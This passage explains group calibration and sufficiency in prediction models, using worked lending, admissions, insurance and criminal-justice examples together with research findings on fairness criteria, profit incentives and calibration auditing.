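The effect of missing group information is easiest to see when the features reveal nothing about group. Suppose two equally large groups have the same mix of features, but at every value of the features the outcome rate is 0.2 higher in group a than in group b. Among loan applicants with one missed payment, for example, the default rate is 0.4 in group a and 0.2 in group b. The best score without group membership is 0.3 for all of these applicants, which is 0.1 too low for group a and 0.1 too high for group b. The same errors occur at every other value of the features.

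The excess risk is 0.1², or 0.01, and the sufficiency gap is 0.1, the largest value the bound allows. A million more cases would only confirm that the average default rate among these applicants is 30%.

The average error shrinks if the features indicate the group. Suppose they divide people into two types, one 95% group a and the other 95% group b, and the groups still differ by 0.2 within each type. The average error is then about 0.02, but the error remains large for people whose features are typical of the other group. A member of group b in the mostly group-a type gets a score that is 0.19 too high.

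Datasets with many features often reveal a person's group even if no single feature does. *Classification* calls this redundant encoding. Suppose the features are independent within each group, and each follows a normal distribution whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. One such feature is enough to guess the group correctly for 54% of people, 100 features for 84%, and 400 for 98%. A browsing history can contain hundreds of such weak signals, but a short list of hand-picked features may contain few.

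Missing group information is zero if people with the same features have the same outcome rate whatever their group (Y ⊥ A | X). In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues compare several ways groups can differ. They find that only one of these guarantees the condition, the one where features are distributed differently across groups but lead to the outcome in the same way.

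The condition generally fails when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Suppose 50% of group a and 20% of group b are ill, and in both groups a pattern of symptoms is four times as common among ill people as among healthy people. Of the people with the pattern, 80% in group a and 50% in group b are ill. If the groups are the same size, a model that ignores group gives everyone with the pattern a score of 0.68, which is too low for group a and too high for group b. Such a model tends to over-predict the outcome in the group where it is rarer.

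Pfohl and colleagues confirmed these predictions in simulations. Models that used group membership were calibrated in every simulated setting, while models that didn't were miscalibrated within groups whenever group membership helped predict the outcome beyond what the features did, unless the features almost fully separated the groups. In US census data the miscalibration was small, but models without race and ethnicity violated sufficiency for nearly all the racial and ethnic groups when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

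### When no score can be sufficient

When a developer doesn't know group membership, sometimes no score satisfies sufficiency, not even a less accurate one. Benger and Ligett (2025) prove this in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. They use mutual information, I(U; V), which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so sufficiency means that I(A; Y | R) = 0.

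The information that the score and the outcome together contain about group can be added up in two orders:

I(A; R) + I(A; Y | R) = I(A; Y) + I(A; R | Y).

The last term cannot be negative, and a score computed from the features cannot contain more information about group than the features do. It follows that

I(A; Y | R) ≥ I(A; Y) − I(A; X).

If the features contain less information about group than the outcome does, the right-hand side is positive and no score computed from the features is sufficient. In the lending example, the features contain no information about group, while the outcome contains about 0.035 bits if the base rates are 40% and 20%. Every score therefore fails, including one that gives everybody the same number.

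The threshold is low in this example, since a single feature that identifies the group correctly 61% of the time provides slightly more than 0.035 bits. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a sufficient score exists, but Benger and Ligett simulate a case where one exists even though the features miss part of the relation between group and outcome. Ordinary training may not find such a score, because it minimises loss and another score may predict better. Liu and colleagues show that the sufficiency gap of R_X is at most a constant times √I(Y; A | X), so the gap is small whenever group adds little to what the features already indicate about the outcome.

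The theorem also implies that once a score or set of features contains less information about group than the outcome does, further processing cannot restore sufficiency without new data, because processing alone cannot add information about group. If a developer strips all traces of group from a dataset before sharing it, no later user who works from that dataset alone can achieve sufficiency when base rates differ.

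Benger and Ligett conclude that their result strengthens the case against "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting protected attributes such as race or sex from the data. Deleting an attribute changes little if the remaining features encode it, but otherwise can create a sufficiency gap that no amount of data will close. In the lending example, deletion makes group a look safer than it is and group b look riskier, which shifts part of the cost of group a's defaults onto group b.

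Deleting group membership can also hurt everyone. An example in the appendix to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a bank that lends profitably to half of each group when it knows applicants' group membership, and to nobody when it doesn't, because a feature predicts repayment differently in the two groups. Suppose, for instance, that 90% of applicants with the feature and 10% of those without it repay in group a, and that the rates are reversed in group b. If the groups are equally large and half of each has the feature, a model without group membership gives everyone a score of 0.5. A bank that requires a 60% chance of repayment then lends to no one. The score still satisfies sufficiency, because half of each group repays.

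### Over-prediction in admissions testing

College admissions tests provide the best-documented real case of a persistent gap. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), published by the College Board, which owns the SAT, examined the first-year grades of 223,858 students at 171 colleges. It used Cleary's method, which compares each group's actual grades with the predictions of a line common to all groups. The researchers fitted one such line at each college, then averaged the differences between actual and predicted grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. A negative average means that students earned lower grades than the line predicted.

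| Group | SAT | High school grades | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Asian | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| White | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

The differences are small compared with the standard deviation of grades (0.81), and Marini and colleagues call them minor. But they have the same direction as in earlier research, and the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them in the larger groups.

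Random error in the test is enough to cause over-prediction of grades for a lower-scoring group, even if the error is equally large in both groups and favours neither. Suppose that grades depend on readiness for college, which the test measures imperfectly. Two groups of equal size average 500 and 600 points. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 100, and 80% of their variance reflects real differences in readiness.

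An applicant from the first group who scores 600 is 100 points above the group's average, and on average a fifth of that distance is luck, so the best estimate of the applicant's readiness is 580. An applicant from the second group with the same score is exactly average for that group, so the best estimate is 600. A single line fitted to everyone predicts 592 for both. On average, it over-predicts readiness by 8 points in the first group and under-predicts it by 8 points in the second.

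Sufficiency fails here because the model lacks group information. When a test score is noisy, the group's average adds information about a person's readiness that the score doesn't capture. Training on more students would not change the line, but a more reliable test would bring the two groups' estimates at the same score closer together, and a perfect test would make them equal.

If this account is right, adding a second measure of readiness should reduce the error. For Black students, the over-prediction is indeed smaller with test scores and high school grades together than with either alone. For Hispanic students, adding high school grades to the SAT makes almost no difference. The results for women contradict the account. Women in the sample had lower average SAT scores than men, so noise alone would make the line over-predict their grades, but it under-predicts them.

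Other factors must therefore contribute. Marini and colleagues list the quality of earlier schooling, experiences at college and the choice of courses with stricter or more lenient grading, and note that researchers have struggled to separate these causes. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* uses admissions records and transcripts from several highly selective US colleges and finds that test scores do not under-predict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. This result is compatible with either accurate prediction or over-prediction.

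### Small groups and heavy regularisation

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights that developers use to limit estimation error, replaces random errors with systematic ones, and small groups bear most of the cost. Suppose a model gives everyone a baseline score and adds an adjustment c for the n members of a small group, whose true rate is d above the baseline. If the developer holds the baseline fixed and penalises the adjustment by λc², training minimises

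n(d − c)² + λc², which gives c = d × n/(n + λ).

With λ = 100, a group of 10,000 people gets 99% of the adjustment it needs, but a group of 100 gets only half, so the small group's scores stay too close to the majority's.

A penalty on all the weights also pulls everyone's score towards the population average. This tends to make scores too low in groups with high base rates and too high in groups with low ones. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their income models, the prediction loss and the sufficiency gap rose together.

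Including group membership as a feature doesn't always produce sufficiency. In the census data of Pfohl and colleagues, income scores violated sufficiency for people in the racial category "Other", even when the model used race and ethnicity. Training a separate model for each group reduced the violation. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the data included few of its members.

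### Objectives that favour extreme scores

The decomposition and the wider theorem assume proper losses, but many common objectives are not proper, including accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. *Classification* explains that the most accurate rule predicts "yes" for everyone whose probability of the outcome is above one half. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so training only for accuracy does not teach a model to distinguish between them.

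The incentive is worse if the model picks its answer at random, with probabilities equal to its own confidence. Suppose the outcome has probability q, the model answers "yes" with probability v, and each correct answer earns one point. The expected reward is one minus the expected absolute error, so it is again a straight line in v, highest at v = 1 whenever q is above one half. If q is 0.7, a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time earns 0.58 points on average, and a model that always answers "yes" earns 0.70. Training with this reward pushes the model towards complete confidence. A similar incentive may help explain the loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

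Hinge loss, which developers use to train classifiers called support vector machines, has a similar effect. The loss is max(0, 1 − t) if the outcome occurs and max(0, 1 + t) if it doesn't, where t is the model's output. For t between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 + t(1 − 2q), another straight line. The best output is 1 if q is above one half and −1 if it is below, so it only shows whether the probability is above or below one half.

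Scores that take only two values usually violate sufficiency when base rates differ, for the same reason that a cutoff can break predictive parity. A score of 1 tends to overstate risk more in the group with the lower base rate, because a larger share of the people who score 1 in that group have a risk just above one half. A score of 0 tends to understate risk more in the group with the higher base rate. A lender's profit from accepting or rejecting applicants is also not a proper loss.

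### Populations that change after training

A model's scores can be close to the best possible for its training data and still fail sufficiency in the population where people use it. Pfohl and colleagues find that when the training data are a selected part of that population, whether sufficiency holds depends on what determined the selection.

If selection depends only on the features or the group, the best possible score remains calibrated by group. Surveying twice as many women as men, for example, doesn't change how often women with given features have the outcome.

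If selection into the training data depends only on the outcome, the score loses its calibration but keeps sufficiency. Developers often select this way when an outcome is rare. Suppose a lender keeps every defaulter and a quarter of the people who repaid. This multiplies the odds of default by four, so applicants with a true probability of 20% get a score of 50%. Since this happens in every group, the same relabelling of scores corrects the error for all of them.

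If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, sufficiency generally fails. Suppose the lender instead keeps a quarter of the people who repaid from group a and half of those from group b. Among people with a score of 50%, the true probability of default is then 20% in group a and 33% in group b. The score overstates the risk in both groups, but more in group a because its data overrepresent defaulters more.

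Models that don't use group membership are more fragile, because their scores also depend on the mix of groups in the training data. In the earlier example, where 40% of group a and 20% of group b default, data that are 90% group a would produce a score of 0.38 instead of 0.3. This score is 0.02 too low for group a and 0.18 too high for group b.

The same logic applies to changes over time. If a recession multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor, the best possible score remains sufficient, although it is too low for everyone. If the recession affects one group more than another, the score understates that group's risk by more and is no longer sufficient. When the model is only an approximation, a change in the features alone can also make calibration differ between groups, because training fitted the model to the kinds of people who were common in the old data.

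### Outcomes observed only for accepted people

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a college sees grades only for students who enrol. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this selective way **selective labels**. They differ from recording errors because the records may be correct but incomplete.

If past acceptance depended only on the model's features and the group, the accepted applicants are representative of all applicants with the same features and group. But the bank still has no data on the kinds of applicants it always rejected. The model must extrapolate to score them, and those scores may be too high or too low.

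A harder problem arises if past decision-makers used information they did not record. Suppose applicants with a certain credit history default 30% of the time in both groups. By interviewing them, a loan officer can separate the half who default 10% of the time from the half who default 50% of the time. The officer accepts all of them from group a, but only the safer half from group b. The bank's records then show default rates of 30% in group a and 10% in group b.

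A model that is trained on these records and uses group membership gives equally risky applicants a score of 0.3 or 0.1, depending on their group. Stricter past screening of a group thus tends to make the score understate the risk of its new applicants. A model that does not use group membership gives all these applicants the same score, about 0.23 if the groups have the same number of applicants. That score is too low for both groups, but it satisfies sufficiency among applicants.

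An audit that uses only the bank's records would give the opposite result for both models. Among accepted applicants, the model with group membership appears perfectly calibrated by group, while the model without it appears to violate sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues warn that an auditor cannot detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how the selection worked. The bank could find them by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and recording who repays.

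## Does maximising profit lead to sufficiency as well?

A bank or an insurer trains models to make money, and values accurate prediction only as a means to that. Profit gives it some reason to want scores that satisfy sufficiency, meaning that they are calibrated by group, because wrong scores lead to bad decisions. For decisions, sufficiency means predictive parity, where the share of accepted people who turn out well is the same in every group, and so is the share of rejected people who do. A profit-seeking firm's decisions generally violate predictive parity unless it can predict almost perfectly.

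### The profit-maximising threshold

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 6 units on each default, a ratio that *Classification* uses for illustration. Here the outcome is repayment, so a high score is good. A loan to someone who repays with probability q has an expected profit of

q − 6(1 − q) = 7q − 6,

which is positive if q is above 6/7, or about 0.857. A lender with enough money to make every profitable loan should approve everyone above this threshold and reject everyone below it. In general, if a repaid loan earns g and a default costs c, the threshold is c/(c + g). The applicant's group doesn't appear in the formula. A lender that set a different threshold for one group would either make loans to that group that lose money on average or turn down loans that would earn some.

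The rule works only if the scores are right. If applicants with a score of 0.90 repay 80% of the time, the lender expects to earn 0.3 units per loan but loses 0.4. Violations of sufficiency can also reduce profit. Suppose half the applicants who score 0.87 are from group a, of whom 92% repay, and half are from group b, of whom 82% repay. The score is right on average, and approving all of them earns 0.09 units per applicant. A lender that noticed the difference and approved only those from group a would earn 0.44 per loan, or 0.22 per applicant. Where the law forbids such a rule, as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does for race and sex, the lender can still look for permitted features that explain the difference.

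This incentive disappears when an error doesn't change any decision. If 98% of group a and 88% of group b repay at a score of 0.93, the gap between the groups is again 10 points, but both groups are worth lending to, so the lender loses nothing. The same is true of any gap among people whom the lender rightly rejects. The lender could replace every score above 6/7 with 0.99 and every score below it with 0.01 without changing its profit. The true probabilities maximise profit at one fixed threshold, but so do many miscalibrated scores, which means that this profit is not a strictly proper objective.

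Calibration elsewhere starts to pay when the threshold moves, for example because the lender offers loans at several interest rates. Let t be the threshold, and measure profit in units of c + g, so that a loan has an expected profit of q − t. A lender that gives a score of v to someone whose true probability is q makes the wrong decision only if t lies between v and q, and the mistake then costs |q − t|. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and v is above q, the expected cost is

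∫ (t − q) dt from q to v = (v − q)²/2.

The result is the same if v is below q. It equals half the excess squared loss, so a lender that faced every possible threshold would want exactly the scores that minimise squared loss. Real lenders face a narrower range of thresholds, so they profit only from correcting errors that lead to a wrong decision at some threshold in that range.

### From Becker to the outcome test

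The claim about decisions goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1957 described discrimination as a taste. A prejudiced employer acts as if hiring from a certain group carried an extra cost, and gives up profit to avoid it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, traces how this idea became a statistical test. If a firm rejects people who would earn it more than some of those it accepts, it could raise its profit by swapping them. If the two sets of people look alike except that they belong to different groups, the firm is treating the rejected people's group worse at its own expense.

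A firm that demands more of one group accepts only that group's most promising members, so they should do better on average than the people it accepts from other groups. Checking for this difference is called an **outcome test**. In 2001, Knowles, Persico and Todd applied one to police searches of cars. Under this test, if officers find drugs more often when they search white drivers' cars than when they search Black drivers' cars, that is evidence that they search Black drivers on weaker grounds.

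Passing the test amounts to predictive parity for the people selected. Kasy calls this condition "balance for the positive class", but Kleinberg and colleagues use that name for equal average scores among people who have the outcome.

If the test is sound, a firm that maximises profit passes it, and only departures from maximising profit count as unfair. Kasy raises this as a criticism, because he would judge algorithms by their effects on people's welfare.

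### A bound based on lost profit

Kasy supports the argument with a theorem. Let D be 1 if the firm accepts a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the person would turn out well. Accepting someone costs w, a number between 0 and 1, and brings in Y, so the profit is Y − w. (The lender above has w = 6/7.) A firm that could foresee every outcome would accept exactly the people with Y = 1. The profit that an actual firm loses compared with this ideal is its regret,

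regret = w × P(D = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − w) × P(D = 0, Y = 1).

Among the people the firm accepts, the share who turn out well then differs between groups a and b by at most

regret / min(w, 1 − w) × [ 1/P(A = a, D = 1) + 1/P(A = b, D = 1) ].

Replacing D = 1 with D = 0 gives the bound for the people it rejects.

The proof is short. Each mistake costs at least the smaller of w and 1 − w, so the share of people the firm misclassifies is at most regret / min(w, 1 − w). At worst, all the mistakes fall on accepted members of one group, so their error rate is at most this bound divided by their share of the population. The difference between two groups cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

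As mistakes become rare, the bound shrinks towards zero. Kasy concludes that a profit-maximising firm that predicts well comes close to satisfying most fairness criteria. But the theorem compares the firm with one that foresees outcomes, and maximising profit doesn't bring a firm close to that standard if outcomes are hard to predict. A lender may make the best possible use of its information and still have large regret, because some borrowers with a 95% chance of repaying will default.

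With realistic numbers, the bound rules out very little. Suppose a firm misclassifies 10% of people, w is 0.5, and the accepted members of each group make up a quarter of the population. The regret is 0.05, and the bound is 0.05/0.5 × (4 + 4) = 0.8. This can be tightened to 0.4, because the difference between two error rates cannot exceed the larger of them. A gap of 0.4 can occur if every mistake falls on accepted members of group a, since 60% of them then turn out well, compared with 100% in group b. For the lender with w = 6/7, the same rate of mistakes, split equally between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, gives a bound of 2.8, although two shares cannot differ by more than 1.

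The theorem similarly bounds differences in false positive and true positive rates. Separation and sufficiency therefore both hold in the limit, which the incompatibility theorem allows when prediction is perfect. Kasy's lecture slides *Fairness and machine learning* (2026) list perfect predictability among the assumptions under which maximising profit gives predictive parity.

### Infra-marginality

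Even when scores are calibrated, lending decisions based on the profit-maximising threshold can violate predictive parity, as decisions based on a cutoff did in the court example. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 6/7. Half of the approved members of group a score 0.90 and the other half 0.98, while in group b half score 0.87 and half 0.91. Each of these loans is profitable on average, and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone, but 94% of the approved borrowers in group a repay, compared with 89% in group b. The rates differ because the threshold sets only the minimum score, while the repayment rate also depends on how far above it the borrowers score.

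Economists call this the problem of **infra-marginality**, because the difference comes from people well inside the margin, whose approval was never in doubt. It makes outcome tests that compare averages misleading. In the example, such a test would wrongly indicate that the lender demands more of group a. The test could also fail to detect real discrimination. If the lender began to reject members of group b who score 0.87, it would turn away profitable customers from that group alone. Its remaining borrowers from group b would repay 91% of the time, and the test would still indicate bias against group a.

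Kasy gives an example in which even the base rates are equal. Half of the drivers in each group carry drugs, and a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs is above 50%. Half of each group shows some suspicious sign. Among drivers who show it, all of those in one group and three quarters of those in the other carry drugs. The police maximise their objective by searching exactly the drivers who show the sign, but the hit rates are 100% in the first group and 75% in the second.

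In the model of Knowles and colleagues, drivers respond to the police. If people become less likely to carry drugs when officers search them more often, hit rates may even out within each group, and a group's average hit rate is then a good guide to the rate among drivers whom officers only just decide to search. Loan applicants' repayment rates don't tend to even out in this way. A sound test for lending therefore has to compare applicants whom the lender only just accepts, since an unbiased lender earns the same from them whatever their group.

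### The cost of decisions that satisfy sufficiency

To equalise the repayment rates in the example, the lender could stop approving members of group b who score 0.87, which raises that group's rate to 91%. It would then have to lower group a's rate from 94% to 91%, either by approving only one in seven of the applicants who score 0.98 or by lending to applicants who score below 6/7, whose loans lose money on average.

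In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz show that such odd choices can be the most profitable way to comply. They first require equal success rates only among the people selected. Once the decision-maker chooses a common success rate, the average profit per selected person is fixed, so total profit depends on how many people it selects. If the common rate is above a group's base rate, the decision-maker can select the most people by starting with those most likely to succeed and working down until the average falls to the required rate. If the common rate is below the group's base rate, even selecting everyone would give too high an average, so the largest permissible selection starts with the people least likely to succeed and leaves out those most likely to.

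Baumann and colleagues simulate a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it would ordinarily lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.3. On average, 39% of one group and 60% of the other would repay. When the groups are equally large, the most profitable rule that satisfies sufficiency sets a threshold of 0.44 for the group with the lower rate and 0.08 for the other. Sufficiency therefore makes loans harder to get for the group that already had fewer good scores. When the group with the higher rate is only a tenth as large as the other, the best rule sets a threshold of 0.37 for the large group and lends to members of the small group only if their chance of repaying is below 0.84.

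The same researchers trained a model on the Broward County data that ProPublica collected and found that whether it complied depended on how they weighted the two kinds of mistake.

- If detaining someone who would not reoffend is ten times as bad as releasing someone who would, a single threshold of 0.85 gives the same predictive value, 92%, for white and non-white defendants.
- With the weights reversed, the threshold is 0.15 and the predictive values are 42% for white defendants and 50% for non-white defendants. To equalise them, the best rule raises the threshold for white defendants to 0.27 and lowers it to 0.05 for the others, almost all of whom it would detain.

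Full predictive parity also requires equal outcome rates among the people rejected. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying full parity must treat people unfairly within every group but one, by selecting some while rejecting others in the same group who have better prospects. With more groups, there may be no rule that satisfies the requirement.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, find the most accurate compliant rule for scores that take a limited number of values, as most scores do in practice. Let π be a group's base rate, μ the share of the group that the rule selects, p the outcome rate among those selected and q the outcome rate among those rejected. These quantities always satisfy

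π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a given μ, a threshold makes p as high and q as low as possible. Replacing part of the rule with random selection moves both rates towards π. The decision-maker can therefore match the rates of a group whose scores separate people well to those of a group whose scores don't, by ignoring some of what it knows about the first group. The best compliant rule usually needs some of this randomness.

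Benger and Ligett apply the method to US credit scores, which they treat as calibrated by group. The most accurate rule without a fairness requirement is right about 88.2% of people. Among those it selects, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people do not default. Among those it rejects, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would not have defaulted. Under the best rule with predictive parity, 91% of those selected and 23% of those rejected in each group would not default. This rule is right about 86.8% of people, so it makes roughly an eighth more mistakes. The formula above implies that the share of Black people selected falls by about 15 percentage points, while the share of white people selected changes little.

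Accuracy fell less when Benger and Ligett used census data from California to predict who earns more than a certain amount and required parity between men and women. It dropped only from 81.9% to 81.7%, and the remaining gaps in outcome rates averaged less than half a percentage point. Both results are about accuracy, which corresponds to profit only if the two kinds of mistake cost the same. Parity could affect profit differently for a lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

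### Insurance pricing

Insurers have a stronger reason than lenders to want calibration across the range of scores, because they use their estimates to set prices. *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) starts from what actuaries call autocalibration, which means that customers who pay a given premium make claims that on average equal that premium, leaving aside taxes and expenses. This is calibration with claim amounts in place of a yes-or-no outcome.

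Competition can extend the requirement to groups. Suppose customers who pay €500 a year cost the insurer €600 on average if they belong to group a and €400 if they belong to group b. With equal numbers of each, the insurer breaks even. But a rival can attract group b by offering them €450, leaving the first insurer with customers who cost more than they pay. Actuaries call this adverse selection. An insurer can protect itself by breaking even at every premium within each group that a rival could identify, which amounts to calibration by group.

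Denuit and colleagues also adopt a version of sufficiency as their standard of fairness, following an ethical argument that Baumann and Michele Loi made in 2023. Under this standard, customers who pay the same premium should receive the same benefits on average, whatever their group. If an insurer's premiums are already autocalibrated, meeting this standard makes them calibrated by group.

As with the scores discussed earlier, correcting premiums within groups cannot raise the expected prediction loss. The researchers measured the improvement on 677,991 French motor policies. Their initial model underpriced the riskiest policies, even though they had fitted it by maximum likelihood. Calibrating it for all customers together reduced the deviance, a measure of prediction loss, from 36,311 to 33,883 on new data. Calibrating it within three bands of vehicle age reduced this further to 33,780,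 so the correction by group accounted for only about 4% of the total improvement. Vehicle age is not a protected trait, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would be for disability or health.

Discrimination law can prevent insurers from satisfying sufficiency. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women with the same risk factors the same premium. If these men and women differ in their claims, the premiums generally don't satisfy sufficiency. Denuit and colleagues show that correcting the premiums would make them depend on sex, which the law forbids. Insurers generally still use sex in their internal cost estimates, so they can work out which customers subsidise which.

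Maximising profit can also move prices away from sufficiency. Denuit and colleagues assume that premiums depend only on risk, which excludes practices such as price walking, where an insurer raises prices for customers who stay. An insurer with some market power may charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave. If members of group a compare offers less often, it might charge them €100 above their expected claims and members of group b only €50 above theirs. Among customers who pay €500, those in group a then have expected claims of €400 and those in group b €450. Kasy warns that pricing algorithms may learn such differences between groups without anyone intending it.

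### Short-run and long-run profit in consumer lending

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, ran an outcome test that avoids the infra-marginality problem. They studied a British company that makes high-cost loans. Its examiners approve or reject applications on the spot but cannot change the size or terms of a loan. The company assigns first-time applicants by blind rotation to examiners of the same nationality, so within a branch it is effectively random whether an applicant gets a strict or lenient examiner.

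Marginal applicants are those whom lenient examiners approve but strict ones would reject. Because both kinds of examiner see similar applicants, the researchers could estimate the company's profit on marginal loans by comparing the extra amount lenient examiners lend with the extra profit that results. They did this separately for each group.

| Marginal applicants | Difference in long-run profit per applicant |
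|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with people born in the UK | £570 more |
| Older compared with younger applicants | £347 more |
| Women compared with men | No statistically significant difference |

An unbiased lender that maximised long-run profit would earn the same from marginal applicants in every group. This lender was turning away immigrants and older people who would have been profitable. Ordinary comparisons of borrowers, which don't isolate marginal applicants, suggested much less bias.

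Dobbie and colleagues found no bias against immigrants or older applicants when they used the short-run measure of default by which the company judged its examiners. Both groups were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ready cash. An examiner who wanted only to avoid early defaults would therefore reject too many of these applicants, even without prejudice. This may also explain how bias survives competition, which in Becker's account should favour lenders that don't discriminate.

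A model trained to predict early default would have the same flaw, even if its scores were perfectly calibrated by group for that outcome. At the same score, immigrants would tend to be more profitable for the company than other applicants. Dobbie and colleagues instead trained a model to predict long-run profit and compared its choices with the examiners'. They estimate that using it would raise profit per applicant by about 61% at the margin and by more than 21% over all applicants, while removing the bias.

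## How well calibrated by group are real models?

Although nobody can compute a real model's excess risk, an auditor can check its calibration. This requires only the scores, outcomes and group memberships of people who were not in the training data. Researchers have checked calibration on credit scores, court records, census surveys, medical images and online comments. When a model fits well, they usually find small calibration gaps between large groups. Small groups tend to show larger gaps, but the samples are often too small to distinguish a real error from chance.

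### Commercial credit scores

*Classification* analyses US credit scores from 2003, using figures the Federal Reserve published on 174,047 people, of whom 133,165 were white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The scores came from TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, and the Federal Reserve rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The outcome was serious delinquency, such as a payment at least 90 days late or a new account with a collection agency.

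The textbook plots the share of people at each score who avoided delinquency, with one curve for each of four racial groups. The curves are "reasonably well aligned". This is evidence of approximate sufficiency rather than calibration, because the scores run from 0 to 100 and are not probabilities.

Lenders relied on this commercial score, so the result is better evidence about real models than a laboratory test would be. But the textbook gives no figure for the remaining gap, and TransUnion's model is secret, so outsiders don't know which outcome the company trained it to predict. The data also cover only people who had both a score and a recorded outcome, which leaves out anyone without a credit history.

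### Income, reoffending and the census

Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on two datasets. The larger one, Adult, is the income dataset from their experiments on sample size and has 14 features for each person. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the people, sorted people into ten score bins of equal width, and compared the share of high earners in each bin between groups.

With all the features available, the score was close to calibrated by race and by sex. Without the group attribute, its calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every bin. Other features can partly replace the missing one, since the Adult data include, for example, whether a person is a husband or a wife. The score also came close to sufficiency for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and weekly hours, and for combinations of race and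 sex. As the theory predicts, more training data did not reduce the violation of separation.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is a weak test, however. Suppose a bin contains 200 people from each of two groups, and about half of them have the outcome. Each interval then extends about 7 percentage points either way, so the two overlap until the observed rates differ by about 14 points. A direct test of the difference would detect a gap of 10 points.

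The second dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, whose COMPAS scores ProPublica had examined. Liu and colleagues trained their own logistic regression on seven features to predict who would reoffend within two years, rather than using the COMPAS scores. Their model was largely calibrated by race, sex and age, except in bins with very few people. As the training sample grew, the sufficiency gap by race shrank, but the gap by sex stayed at about 0.03.

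The gap of 0.03 is hard to interpret because most of it could be noise. About a fifth of the defendants were women, so a bin of 180 people, roughly what a test set of this size allows, would contain 36 women and 144 men. Even if women and men with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, their observed rates would differ by about 7 points on average through chance. The women's rate would be off the joint rate by four fifths of that difference and the men's by one fifth, which gives an average gap of about 0.02. Training on more people would not remove this noise, because it comes from the test set. If the gap is real, however, it corresponds to a difference of about 9 points between women and men with the same score. The average gap is much smaller than that because most of the people are men, whose rate is close to the joint rate.

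*Classification* repeats the exercise with newer data and a different model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The authors trained it to predict income from census surveys in California, Texas and Florida, using a standard software library and no fairness constraint. On new data, the calibration curves for men and women ran very close to the ideal line, as did those for white, Black and Asian people. These racial groups were the three largest in three populous states, so the example shows what happens when data are plentiful. It doesn't test the small groups for which the theory gives the weakest guarantee.

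### COMPAS scores of women and men

The COMPAS tool shows that a score can be roughly calibrated for one set of groups and clearly miscalibrated for another. Its scores were approximately calibrated by race in the Broward data, as Chouldechova found, but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women.

High risk covers scores from 8 to 10, so part of this difference could arise if men in that range tended to have higher scores than women. But the range includes only three scores, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 14 percentage points. A judge who assumed the label meant the same for everyone would overestimate the danger from women. We would expect this error when women reoffend less than men with similar records and the score does not fully account for this.

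### What a calibration test can detect

The Broward example shows that small samples can produce apparent gaps and that averages can hide real ones. The choice of bins is another difficulty.

Most tests of calibration sort people into bins, because few people share the same score. The usual measure, expected calibration error, compares the average score in each bin with the outcome rate there and averages the sizes of the differences over everyone. Narrow bins contain few people, so chance produces large differences. If a perfectly calibrated score is tested on 140 people spread evenly over ten bins, the measured error will still be about 0.08 on average. With 14,000 people, it will be about 0.008.

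Wide bins reduce the noise, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Wide bins can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated by group. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, and that in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 the members of group a average 0.62 and those of group b 0.68. Their outcome rates then differ by 6 percentage points. This difference would appear as a violation of sufficiency in a test that compares outcome rates between groups, as Liu and colleagues' estimate does. Comparing each group's outcome rate with its own average score avoids this error.

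*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure of calibration error that doesn't use bins and that separates the size of the error from the strength of the evidence for it. The measure sorts people by score and finds the stretch of neighbouring scores where the number of people who had the outcome differs most from the sum of the scores. Dividing this difference by the total number of people gives the size of the error. Dividing the result by σ, a standard error that shrinks as the sample grows, gives the strength of the evidence. For a perfectly calibrated score, this ratio averages about 1.6 in large samples, so a value somewhat above 1.6 is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

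An error of 0.05 might equal 2σ for one model and 20σ for another. If the average of R(1 − R) is 0.2, the first sample has about 320 people and the second about 32,000. In the smaller sample, the error could easily be due to chance.

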